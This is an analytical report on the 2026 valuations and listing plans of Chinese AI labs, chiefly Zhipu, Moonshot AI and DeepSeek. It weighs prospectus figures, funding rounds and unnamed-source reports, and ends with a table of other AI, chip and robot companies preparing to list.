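Zhipu's IPO raised HK$5.0 billion before costs, or 4.5 billion yuan. Its directors cited that money and 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit when they concluded that the company could keep operating for another year. According to the broker uSMART's summary of the prospectus, Zhipu expected net proceeds of HK$4.17 billion and planned to spend about 70% of them, HK$2.92 billion, on research into AI models. That would pay for about seven months of research at the early 2026 rate of spending. Unsurprisingly,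 Zhipu announced its plan for a Shanghai share sale within five months of listing.

### Zhipu's valuation on three dates

A common valuation measure for a company without profits is its market value divided by its revenue over the last twelve months. Zhipu's revenue for the year to June 2026 was 1.49 billion yuan (the 2025 total, minus the first half of 2025, plus the first half of 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value | Revenue, last twelve months | Value divided by revenue |
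|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January, IPO price | HK$116.20 | HK$52 billion (47 billion yuan) | 0.72 billion yuan | 65 |
| 22 June, peak during the day | HK$2,980 | HK$1,329 billion (1,140 billion yuan) | 1.49 billion yuan | 770 |
| 1 September | HK$1,230 | HK$573 billion (491 billion yuan) | 1.49 billion yuan | 330 |

The first two market values are based on an assumed 446 million shares, the number implied by Zhipu's price and market value on 10 June. The September value is based on an assumed 466 million, from the closing figures for 31 August in 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). The increase suggests that Zhipu issued new shares between those dates. The September price comes from Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). It may have changed by December, when the shares were still volatile. They rose more than 8% on the morning of 1 December, according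 to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026).

At its June peak, Zhipu was valued at nearly 1,600 times its 2025 revenue, the latest figure buyers had before the first-half results came out. MiniMax's July share sale valued it at about HK$94 billion, or 72 times its revenue over the previous twelve months.

For someone who bought Zhipu at the September price to earn 10% a year for five years, the company's market value would have to reach about 790 billion yuan, assuming it issues no more shares. If the market then valued Zhipu at 25 times its annual profit, and its profit margin were 25%, it would need a profit of 32 billion yuan on revenue of 127 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 143% a year from its level over the last twelve months. At a 15% profit margin, Zhipu would need revenue of 211 billion yuan and growth of about 169% a year.

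The company cannot currently achieve even the lower profit margin. Its gross profit, which was 26.4% of revenue in the first half, has to cover research, marketing and administration, and research alone cost more than twice its revenue. Issuing more shares, as Zhipu plans to do in Shanghai, would raise the required growth further.

### The case that the price can be justified

The last twelve months may be a poor starting point for a company growing as fast as Zhipu. Its managers told investors that annual recurring revenue from the API platform had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August, up from $1 billion in early July. They multiplied August's revenue by twelve to get the $1.6 billion, so August alone must have brought in about 0.9 billion yuan, almost as much as the whole first half.

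At that rate, the September market value was about 46 times annual revenue instead of 330. The growth needed in the 25% profit case falls from 143% a year to about 64%, which is still demanding but no longer absurd. The IPO price also looks cheap now, since it was 65 times revenue in January but would be only about four times revenue at the August rate.

Zhipu's earlier figure for annual recurring revenue proved fairly accurate. The company reported about 1.7 billion yuan with its 2025 results, although its API business had earned only 190 million in all of 2025. API revenue in the following half-year was 825 million, equivalent to 1.65 billion a year.

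Customers have also accepted higher prices so far. In June Zhipu raised its API prices by at least 30% while Chinese rivals were cutting theirs, according to 财联社's *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026). Usage continued to rise, and the adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1 in a year. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS, argued that rapid revenue growth would help justify such companies' valuations, but also thought the shares carried a premium because so few model developers were listed.

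### The case that it cannot

Zhipu may struggle to keep its prices high because rivals offer similar products for less. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) compares developers' July prices for a million tokens of output. Anthropic's Fable cost $50, Moonshot's Kimi K3 $15, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about $0.87. Zhipu can raise its price substantially and still undercut Anthropic, but DeepSeek was already charging about a fifth of Zhipu's price. Zhipu's shares fell 40% in the two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which suggests investors had little confidence that Zhipu's lead would last.

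Most of these models are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for download. A customer with suitable hardware can run it without paying the developer. Zhipu releases its own models this way, so it competes partly with free copies of them.

In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it describes as better than GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. 第一财经's *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026) reports that Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told investors that the price of any given level of intelligence would keep falling, and that only models able to do new kinds of work would have room for higher prices. If so, Zhipu has to keep spending on new models to hold its prices. Its gross profit grew by about 156 million yuan in the first half from a year earlier, while research spending grew by 537 million.

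Brokers' forecasts offered little support for the price either. In June, China Merchants Securities expected Zhipu's revenue to be 3.5 billion yuan in 2026, 8.1 billion in 2027 and 15 billion in 2028, according to Securities Times' *智谱市值破万亿港元 国产大模型获稀缺性溢价* (2026). Revenue would then have to double every year for three years to reach 127 billion by 2031. JPMorgan had predicted that Zhipu would first make a profit in 2029. Soon after MiniMax's IPO, Citic Securities valued the company at 30 times its expected 2026 sales, well below its market value at the time, according to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026).

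At August's rate, Zhipu's sales would total about 10.8 billion yuan a year, more than China Merchants Securities forecast for 2027 but less than it forecast for 2028. This comparison depends heavily on one month of unaudited sales. If sales held steady, August to December would bring in about 4.5 billion yuan, so the 2026 accounts should show whether August was typical. They will also show the margin on those sales. Zhipu's September share price required both fast growth and a high profit margin. The growth is well documented, but nothing in the company's accounts so far supports a margin of 15%, let alone 25%.

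### Labs that have not filed

Investors can't infer much about the finances of Moonshot and DeepSeek from these accounts. Zhipu's 2025 results were a poor guide even to its own business six months later, when its main source of revenue had changed and its gross margin had dropped by more than a third. DeepSeek's prices may be low because it runs its models very cheaply or because it sells below cost, and investors can't tell which from Zhipu's costs.

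Moonshot's first prospectus may well show an enormous net loss. Its valuation has risen steeply, and if its investors hold preferred shares like MiniMax's, every increase will have added to the loss. The adjusted loss and the cash-flow statement will be much better measures of how fast it is spending. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't check its reported revenue and cash against audited accounts.

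## Unnamed sources on Moonshot AI's plan to list in Hong Kong

Moonshot has mostly stayed silent or declined to comment on its listing plan, apart from one denial in August. Judging by later reports, the unnamed sources predicted the company's valuation among private investors well but its listing date poorly.

### July: Kimi K3 and the shareholder resolution

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it was the largest open-weight model yet. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Moonshot's own tests put K3 close to Anthropic's Fable 5, and that one independent ranking put it first. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had expected Chinese labs to need another six months to get that close. Gordon wrote that Moonshot claimed a clear win over OpenAI's best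 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Bloomberg wrote that Moonshot ranked K3 behind GPT-5.6 in overall capability.

*Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (Curry, 2026) reports that demand was so strong that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. The company probably lacked the computing power to serve more customers, which was a good reason to raise money quickly. US chip limits make that shortage harder to fix.

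According to the Bloomberg story reposted as *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, Moonshot began considering a Hong Kong listing earlier in 2026 and was already preparing its debut when K3 came out. It had also talked to the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs about working on the offering.

On 18 July, the Chinese news site PEdaily reported a possible date for the listing. A day later, Bloomberg reported the most specific evidence so far, citing "people familiar with the matter" who said Moonshot had sent its shareholders a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing. Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which was made outside business hours.

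Bloomberg wrote that Moonshot was preparing to list "in as early as six months". Six months was the earliest estimate, but headlines soon presented it as a deadline. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) is one example, although its summary still said "as soon as". Six months from 19 July would have been mid-January 2027.

### August: a report and a denial

On the afternoon of 3 August, 东方财富网's *月之暗面计划最早于本月内提交香港IPO申请* (2026) carried a report that Moonshot might apply to list in Hong Kong that month and raise about $3 billion. Within two hours, the Hong Kong newspaper 香港商報 published *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026), whose headline said Moonshot denied that it would apply that month.

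It isn't clear who issued the denial. TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) attributed it to a person familiar with the matter. A month later, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) attributed it to the company.

Moonshot denied only the date in the report. It reportedly applied in the week that began on 31 August, so that date was wrong by a few days at most. A reader who took the denial to mean that Moonshot would not apply would have been more wrong than one who believed the original report.

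### September: the filing and a second listing

The Chinese outlet LatePost reported the confidential application on Wednesday, 2 September, according to Osawa. Moonshot told reporters it had no comment and nothing to disclose. Because the filing was confidential, there was no public document to check.

Two days later, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) cited market reports that Moonshot wanted to raise up to $5 billion, instead of August's figure of $3 billion, and to list before the end of the year. It named Bank of America as overall coordinator, with CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs also involved. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, also described $5 billion as a sum Moonshot was weighing. That would be about seven times what MiniMax raised in its IPO.

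On 10 September the South China Morning Post, again citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot might also list in Shanghai. Ruberry attributed the possible Shanghai listing to Moonshot's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元* added a third reason, weak AI share prices in Hong Kong. According to DoNews, Moonshot would list in Hong Kong first, in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and on the STAR Market later. DoNews labels the article as AI-generated, so its details need confirmation from another source.

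Moonshot could probably meet Shanghai's financial conditions. If its reported sales figures are right, its revenue from April to June alone exceeded the 300 million yuan (about $45 million) a year that the fourth standard requires. But a second listing would require a separate review by the Shanghai exchange. Moonshot would also still have to wait in the Hong Kong queue unless it listed in Shanghai first, and none of these reports suggests it would.

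### October and November: a later date

By early October, the target listing date had moved to 2027. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026) gave early 2027, and Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) gave the first quarter. Kitson reported that Moonshot might begin sounding out investors in October and still hoped to raise as much as $5 billion.

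Kitson also reported that Chinese government agencies had opened data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could change both the date and the amount. This is a more serious risk than a crowded listing queue, because an investigation has no fixed length and the company being investigated may have to warn investors about it in its prospectus. Kitson does not name the agencies or say what they suspect.

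In November, Moonshot disputed financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, that named it as the renter of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. It said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Since Moonshot does contradict some reports, its silence on September's report of a filing is weak evidence that the report was true. The evidence is weak because Hong Kong restricts publicity by companies that are applying to list, and "no comment" is the safe answer whether or not a report is true.

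### From $30 billion to $50 billion

In June, Moonshot was seeking $2 billion in its third funding round in six months, according to Dina's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026). TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) specified that the $30 billion was a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investors' cash. The increases in the two headlines imply that Moonshot was worth between $4.3 billion and $5 billion around the end of 2025.

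Reports of the July round give three different valuations for Moonshot. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, cited a source who said the round had closed at $30 billion. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, cited Bloomberg's figure of $31.5 billion. *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (DoNews, 2026), another machine-written item, gave $35 billion post-money after a raise of more than $3.5 billion. The last two figures very likely describe the same deal before and after the new money is counted, since $31.5 billion plus $3.5 billion is $35 billion. The $30 billion may be a rounded figure or the original asking price.

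The next round followed almost at once. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 5 August that the round had opened, and by October reports said Moonshot had reached the $50 billion valuation.

| 2026 | Reported valuation | Stage of the round | Multiple of June's ARR ($300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $30 billion, pre-money | Seeking investors | 100 |
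| July | $31.5 billion, pre-money | Closing | 105 |
| August and September | $50 billion, pre-money | Seeking investors | 167 |
| October | About $50 billion | Reportedly closed | 167 |

Twice, unnamed sources gave a price and later reports said investors had paid roughly that much. A closed round is better evidence of the company's value than an asking price, because investors who put in billions of dollars presumably check the accounts first. But they usually get preferred shares with extra protection if things go badly, so someone who buys ordinary shares in an IPO at the same valuation gets less for the money.

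### What $300 million of annual recurring revenue means

Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot thought the time was right to list after its annual recurring revenue (ARR) reached $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April. Bloomberg described ARR as "a gauge of future sales", but it predicts them only if the month used to calculate it was typical.

Suppose a lab earns $10 million a month from January to May, then releases a popular feature in June and earns $25 million that month. Its ARR is 12 times $25 million, or $300 million, although it has earned only $75 million in the half-year. If the new customers leave and sales return to $10 million a month, the lab will finish the year with revenue of $135 million, less than half its June ARR, even though it reported both figures honestly and without error.

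If calculated this way, Moonshot's figures mean sales of about $17 million in April and $25 million in June. They don't show how much of that came from monthly subscriptions, which tend to continue, and how much from business customers who pay by usage and can quickly switch to a rival. They also don't show how many subscribers joined on a discount.

Journalists made the number harder to interpret. Curry's headline attributed the $300 million to K3, but Bloomberg's figure was for June and K3 came out in mid-July. 钛媒体's *月之暗面已向投资人发送上市议案，预计最快六个月内在港IPO* reported that ARR had tripled in three months and then multiplied again on K3's release. The tripling fits Bloomberg's numbers only if ARR was about $100 million in March and doubled by April. The claim about K3 appeared on 19 July, three days after the release, so it must rest on a few days of launch sales. Multiplying those sales by a hundred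 or so to estimate annual revenue is even riskier than multiplying a month's sales by twelve.

A valuation of $30 billion is 100 times an ARR of $300 million. That ARR is a year of sales at June's pace, before any costs, and no auditor has publicly confirmed it. At the same valuation, the hypothetical lab whose customers left would be priced at 222 times the revenue it actually earned that year.

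When sales are growing fast, ARR can also understate next year's revenue, because it is only last month's sales multiplied by twelve. Zhipu's earlier ARR figure turned out to be fairly accurate. DoNews reported in September that Moonshot expected ARR of $1 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching that would require growth of about 22% a month from June, almost exactly the pace between April and June. The forecast therefore looks like the spring trend extended to December, and if K3 had multiplied sales in July, $1 billion would be a modest target.

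At $1 billion in sales, Moonshot's $50 billion valuation would be 50 times sales. Zhipu's multiple was about 46 in September, based on its August sales. By that standard, private investors paid a normal price for a Chinese AI lab, but the comparison uses forecast sales for Moonshot and actual sales for Zhipu. It also assumes that Zhipu's price was reasonable.

### Unwinding the offshore structure

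By 19 July Moonshot had begun to dismantle its offshore red-chip structure. Three days later, Dina reported that Moonshot would finish by the end of the month, which would clear the way for the IPO and let it raise money from investors inside China.

Moonshot probably missed that date. Osawa wrote in early September as though the overhaul was over, but DoNews reported on 10 September that it was still incomplete and that Moonshot had to finish it before listing. The Wall Street Journal still described a reorganization on 13 November. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as finished, since shareholders sign the agreements well before the last share transfer and the last official approval.

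Caixin estimated that such an overhaul would take six to twelve months, plus regulatory reviews. If Moonshot started in March, when the regulators' pressure became public, it would have finished between September 2026 and March 2027. If it started in July, it would have finished between January and July 2027. On either assumption, the end of July 2026 was too early, and a listing before the end of the year probably was too. The overhaul is the best-supported explanation for the move to 2027, because it had to come before the listing and separate outlets reported the delay.

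The overhaul may still have saved Moonshot time when the CSRC reportedly tightened its policy on young red-chip companies in November. Moonshot might have avoided the new requirement anyway, because its founders started it in early 2023, close to the cutoff that year. But it did not need to rely on that argument, because it had already been working on the overhaul for at least four months.

### Who gains from the leaks

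Each new round at a higher price raises the paper value of the stakes held by Moonshot's existing shareholders, who include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. The higher price also helps the company, which gives up fewer shares for the same amount of cash.

News of an early IPO helps to raise that price. Suppose an investor buys in at a $50 billion valuation and expects the company to be worth $60 billion when it lists. If the IPO is six months away, the investor expects a 20% gain in half a year. If it is two years away, the same gain comes to less than 10% a year, and the investor will probably want a lower price or stay out. Anyone selling shares in the round therefore has a reason to tell reporters that the listing is close. The banks also have a reason to talk to reporters, because a published role in a large IPO is good advertising and may be hard to take away.

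The timing fits this motive. Bloomberg reported the shareholder resolution as one round was closing. The mistaken report of an August filing came two days before news that the $50 billion round had opened, and the September report came while that round was still open. But Moonshot was raising money almost continuously from June to October, so a leak on nearly any date would have coincided with a round. Many people also see a resolution sent to every shareholder, and one talkative employee at one fund is enough to explain the story.

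The company's same-day denial in August is some evidence that it was not running a campaign itself. If it had been trying to excite investors, it would have had little reason to correct a report that made its IPO look closer, unless it feared trouble with the exchange over publicity. The sources' incentives are a better reason to discount their dates than to doubt that the plan exists. When they got dates wrong, the dates were always too early, as one would expect from people with shares to sell, but also from people who underestimated the paperwork.

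### Early December 2026

Moonshot is still private and has no public prospectus. Its latest reported target for listing is the first quarter of 2027, at most ten weeks later than the six-month timeline mentioned in July. The delay is longer compared with reports in July and September that it would list in 2026.

To list by the end of March, Moonshot must finish its restructuring, get clearance from the CSRC and pass a hearing at the Hong Kong exchange. The CSRC has been slowing approvals for AI companies since September, and the reported data security investigations may still be open. The listing will probably be delayed again. The near-final prospectus that Moonshot must publish after its hearing would be the first public document to show whether June's $25 million was typical.

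## Unnamed sources on DeepSeek's plan to list in Shanghai

DeepSeek seemed to have less reason to sell shares than any other Chinese AI lab. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and High-Flyer had paid for DeepSeek's research since 2023. Fortune (2026) wrote in May that Liang had spent years refusing outside money. Gordon thought High-Flyer could have kept paying for years.

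News of DeepSeek's first funding round came out in mid-April 2026. The round was then expected to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. It closed in June at $7.4 billion, with a valuation above $50 billion.

### The June round

The firmest evidence about the round is a filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that had invested indirectly through a subsidiary and disclosed the deal on 16 July. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the filing put DeepSeek's valuation at more than 350 billion yuan, including the new money. Sacra gives the exact figure implied by a July filing as 350.88 billion yuan, or $51.8 billion.

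Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, or two-fifths of the total. Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, while NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith invested about 3 billion each, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek大动作！首任CFO到位，芯片大佬拟砸50亿入局* (2026). The article also lists DeepSeek's shareholders as of September, using a database of company registrations.

| Shareholder | Stake |
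|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 60.19% |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 31.01% |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership for commercial investors | 8.52% |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 0.28% |

These stakes fit Korrun's figure closely. At a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, the Hangzhou partnership and the state fund together held shares worth 30.9 billion yuan. Adding Liang's 20 billion gives 50.9 billion, almost exactly the reported size of the round. Outsiders therefore supplied about $4.6 billion of the $7.4 billion, including about 1 billion yuan from the state fund.

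### Votes and lock-ups

The commercial investors put their money into the Hangzhou partnership rather than buying DeepSeek shares directly. Liang is its general partner and makes the decisions. The investors get a share of any gains but no votes or board seats, and they accepted a five-year lock-up. The state fund invested directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. These terms come from The Information's unnamed sources. According to The Paypers, Reuters could not verify the details of the round, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The shareholder list confirms that the two kinds of investor invested by different routes, but it doesn't show the voting rights or the lock-up.

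The state fund's 0.28% stake gives it too few votes to block anything Liang wants. Any influence it has comes from the Chinese government's backing.

Liang would probably keep a majority after an IPO. 金融界 puts Liang's combined direct and indirect stake at 81.65%, compared with Bloomberg's July estimate of 78%. If the investors in October's round received $15.9 billion of shares in a company worth $90 billion, and Liang bought none, the 81.65% stake fell to about 67%. If new shares issued in an IPO then made up a tenth of the company, the stake would fall to about 60%.

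Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for major changes, such as amending the company's articles. After a listing, Liang's 60% would not be enough on its own, but he would have about 74% if he also directed the votes of both partnerships. The partnerships would therefore matter more to his control than they do now.

钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* argues that Liang will have to give up some control to go public, because regulators will want to know how the partners' interests convert into listed shares and when the partners can sell. It is probably right about disclosure, since Liang would have to publish accounts and explain the arrangement to outside investors, but he would not have to give them enough votes to overrule him.

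A five-year lock-up from June 2026 would run until mid-2031, about four years after the planned listing. According to 金融界, the business magazine Caijing reported that second-round investors might have to wait only three years, and that first-round investors were discussing changes to match. A long lock-up would protect IPO buyers from early selling by these investors but keep the free float small.

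### July to October: advisers and a second round

On 14 July three news organizations reported the listing plan, each citing its own sources. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek was talking to accountants and banks and wanted to list in 2027. They said it aimed to finish its financial reports by the end of December and apply around the turn of the year. Reuters' sources described an internal target of applying in 2026, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek eyes $74bn valuation in fresh funding round ahead of China IPO* (2026). *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans*, by Yang, Liu and Osawa, cites three people who said a Shanghai listing was possible in 2027. The three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but the plan is still more broadly sourced than Moonshot's six-month timetable was.

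DeepSeek was just opening a second funding round, so its prospective investors and advisers had the same reasons to talk as Moonshot's. Eleven days later DeepSeek told some investors that it was suspending the round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The article's sources attributed the suspension partly to Liang's frustration over viral posts about a meeting with first-round investors. According to the posts, Liang described DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg could not confirm that the transcript of the meeting was genuine.

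The round resumed in early August, with signing due later that month. In late September DeepSeek was still choosing investors. StoneX's *DeepSeek IPO* cites a Financial Times report that Liang was screening them personally, partly to preserve control and avoid complications before the IPO.

Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities for the listing, and the broker would presumably handle the tutoring stage. TechNode reported that the size and price of the offering were still undecided. Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture capital firm GL Ventures, joined DeepSeek as its first chief financial officer on 21 September. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026) described the planned appointment as a step away from being a research lab funded by its founder's hedge fund. Yan's background is in choosing investments, including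 Zhipu and MiniMax, so DeepSeek will probably need other people to prepare three years of accounts for an exchange.

On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed the second round at $15 billion.

### Valuations before and after the new money

Reports of DeepSeek's value differ partly because some are pre-money and others post-money.

| 2026 | Reported valuation | Basis |
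|---|---|---|
| April | $10 billion | Not specified |
| June | 350.88 billion yuan ($51.8 billion) | Post-money |
| July | At least 480 billion yuan ($71 billion) | Pre-money |
| August | About 500 billion yuan ($74.1 billion) | Pre-money |
| October | $90 billion | Very likely post-money |

*China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026) is the source of the August figure. The October figure comes from Crunchbase, which put the round at $15.9 billion, according to Sacra. The $74.1 billion valuation plus the $15.9 billion round is exactly $90 billion, so the two valuations almost certainly describe the same deal.

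The second-round investors paid about 43% more, best measured by comparing the June post-money valuation with the August pre-money one. Comparing $51.8 billion with $90 billion gives 74%, but much of that increase is cash the new investors added.

Two other valuations for June don't fit the shareholder list. Capacity gives a post-money valuation of about 450 billion yuan, and 金融界 gives nearly 400 billion. At 450 billion, the outsiders' 8.8% would have cost almost 40 billion, and with Liang's money the round would have come to nearly 60 billion instead of 51 billion. The 金融界 figure may come from the top of the 350 to 400 billion range in Reuters' *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round* (2026), which appeared before the round closed.

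### Whether DeepSeek had applied by December

DeepSeek almost certainly had not applied to list by early December 2026. A mainland listing plan is easier to check than a confidential Hong Kong filing, because the CSRC publishes a record when a company begins the tutoring that precedes an application. 金融界 reported that DeepSeek had no such record as of 24 September and that tutoring takes at least three months. Even if DeepSeek had started tutoring the next day, it could not normally have applied before 25 December. No report of an application had appeared by early December.

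Moore Threads listed a little over five months after its application was accepted. At that pace, if DeepSeek's application were accepted at the end of December, it would list in early June 2027, just inside the second quarter that Gordon mentioned. The Wall Street Journal's October report of a possible listing "early next year" looks too optimistic.

Waiting for the 2026 accounts may also make the application easier. DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan from January to July and a net loss of about 715 million, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its revenue for all of 2025 was only about 48 million yuan, so it would have needed the fifth STAR standard, which 钛媒体 considers tailor-made for it. Its 2026 revenue should easily pass the 300 million yuan required under the fourth standard.

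The fourth standard would suit DeepSeek better than the fifth, which requires an AI developer to present a definite plan for making money. DeepSeek's managers have told investors that they will put research ahead of short-term commercialization, according to Fan and Li.

### Paying for computing

*DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) attributes Liang's change of mind about outside capital to surging computing costs. DeepSeek's losses of about 100 million yuan a month are too small to explain it, since the June round alone would cover them for more than 40 years.

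DeepSeek's low prices don't seem to be causing its losses either. 金融界 reports that The Information's sources put the gross margin on API sales at 82.9%, more than three times Zhipu's, and the overall margin at 44.6%. The free chatbot probably accounts for most of the difference between DeepSeek's two margins. If the figures are right, DeepSeek can charge so little because its models are cheap to run.

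Future spending is a better explanation. A company spreads the cost of a server over several years in its accounts, so a large order would barely affect the net loss at first. DeepSeek plans to build its own data centers and is reportedly designing its own AI chip. 钛媒体 estimates that designing such a chip costs roughly 3 to 7 billion yuan, and that DeepSeek's total chip spending could pass 10 billion yuan. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and China's most popular chatbot, has budgeted 200 billion yuan for capital spending in 2026. DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about 158 billion yuan in total.

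The second round also attracted investors from the chip industry. Caijing reported in August that the semiconductor fund Shixi Capital planned to invest about 5 billion yuan, including about 1.5 billion from GigaDevice. Zhu Yiming, who controls GigaDevice, also chairs CXMT. DeepSeek may want close ties with suppliers as much as their money, since US export controls limit what it can buy abroad.

Computing costs can therefore explain DeepSeek's private funding rounds, but they are a weaker reason for an IPO soon afterward, because the company has just raised about $23 billion and can't have spent much of it yet.

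### Turning staff options into money

DeepSeek had only about 300 employees in September, and ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals had hired away some of its researchers, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026). DeepSeek was trying to recruit 150 more people. Losing even a few researchers can badly hurt a lab that small.

A share option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Suppose a researcher holds options on 10,000 shares at 100 yuan each, and a funding round then values the shares at 400 yuan each. The options are worth 3 million yuan on paper, but the researcher would have to pay 1 million yuan to use them and could not sell the shares on an exchange. After an IPO and any lock-up period, the researcher can sell at the market price. The profit is 3 million yuan before tax if the price is still 400 yuan, but the options are worthless if it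 has fallen below 100.

At October's valuation, one percent of DeepSeek divided among 300 people would come to $3 million each. Employees at Zhipu and MiniMax already have shares with a market price, and Moonshot can promise its staff the same fairly soon.

DeepSeek could get some of this benefit without listing. The June round gave its shares a price, and a private company with billions in cash can buy shares back from its staff. But employees would depend on Liang to decide when to buy and at what price. A researcher comparing job offers would find publicly traded shares more convincing, which makes retention the strongest of the reported reasons to list.

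### The state's interest

State interest explains why DeepSeek would choose Shanghai better than it explains why the company would go public. US rules keep American investors out of Chinese AI companies, and Semafor reports that geopolitics confines DeepSeek's fundraising to China. Hong Kong's main advantage, access to international funds, therefore matters less to DeepSeek than to most companies. If it listed in Shanghai, it also wouldn't need the CSRC's clearance for overseas listings. Its registered shareholders are already in mainland China, so unlike Moonshot, it doesn't seem to have an offshore structure to unwind.

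TMTPost (钛媒体) suggested in July that the second round was partly a way to bring in more state funds. The later evidence is mixed. The national AI fund was considering a further investment, and an investment arm of the Hefei city government was in talks. But people who spoke to the news site PEdaily said DeepSeek turned away a group of would-be backers in September, some of them state-backed. Liang appears to want official support without many official shareholders. Since DeepSeek has plenty of cash and a founder who dislikes outside interference, it can postpone its IPO much more easily than Moonshot.

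## Filings and announcements: the other companies waiting to list

Moonshot and DeepSeek got most of the attention in July 2026, but at least 13 other Chinese AI, chip and robot companies were preparing to sell shares in Shanghai or Hong Kong. The evidence for their plans ranges from official records to a passing mention in a news story.

In the table, "public filing" means that the Shanghai exchange or the CSRC has published a record of the company's progress. A company statement is weaker evidence, because a company can announce a plan before any regulator has looked at it and drop it later. Press reports are weaker still, because they cite unnamed people or no source at all.

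| Company | Business | Exchange | Latest stage by end of July 2026 | Best evidence | Sum sought | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Humanoid robots | Shanghai | Approved | Public filing | 4.2 billion yuan | Listed in August |
| Enflame | AI processors | Shanghai | Passed exchange review, 15 June | Public filing | 13.5 billion yuan, together with CanSemi | Unconfirmed |
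| CanSemi | Chip manufacturing | Shanghai | Passed exchange review, 15 June | Public filing | See Enflame | Unconfirmed |
| InnoGrit | Chips that control data storage | Shanghai | Passed exchange review, 29 June | Public filing | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| XPHOR | Chips that carry data as light | Shanghai | Filed, 30 June | Public filing | 2.43 billion yuan | Unconfirmed |
| Zhipu | AI models | Shanghai (second listing) | Tutoring complete | Public filing | Up to 15 billion yuan | Not listed |
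| MiniMax | AI models | Shanghai (second listing) | In tutoring | Public filing | Not disclosed | Not listed |
| Kunlunxin | AI processors | Hong Kong | Filed in confidence | Company statement | About $2 billion | No listing reported |
| GigaAI | AI models of the physical world | Hong Kong | Plan | Company statement | Not disclosed | Unconfirmed |
| Moonshot AI | AI models | Hong Kong | Plan | Press report | Up to $5 billion (September report) | Reportedly filed, not listed |
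| DeepSeek | AI models | Shanghai | Plan | Press report | Undecided | Not listed |
| StepFun | AI models | Hong Kong | Plan | Press report | Not disclosed | Not listed |
| YMTC | Flash memory | Shanghai | Plan | Press report | Not disclosed | Unconfirmed |
| AGIBOT | Robots | Hong Kong or Shanghai | Plan (August report) | Press report | Not disclosed | Unconfirmed |
| Deep Robotics | Robots | Hong Kong or Shanghai | Plan (August report) | Press report | Not disclosed | Unconfirmed |

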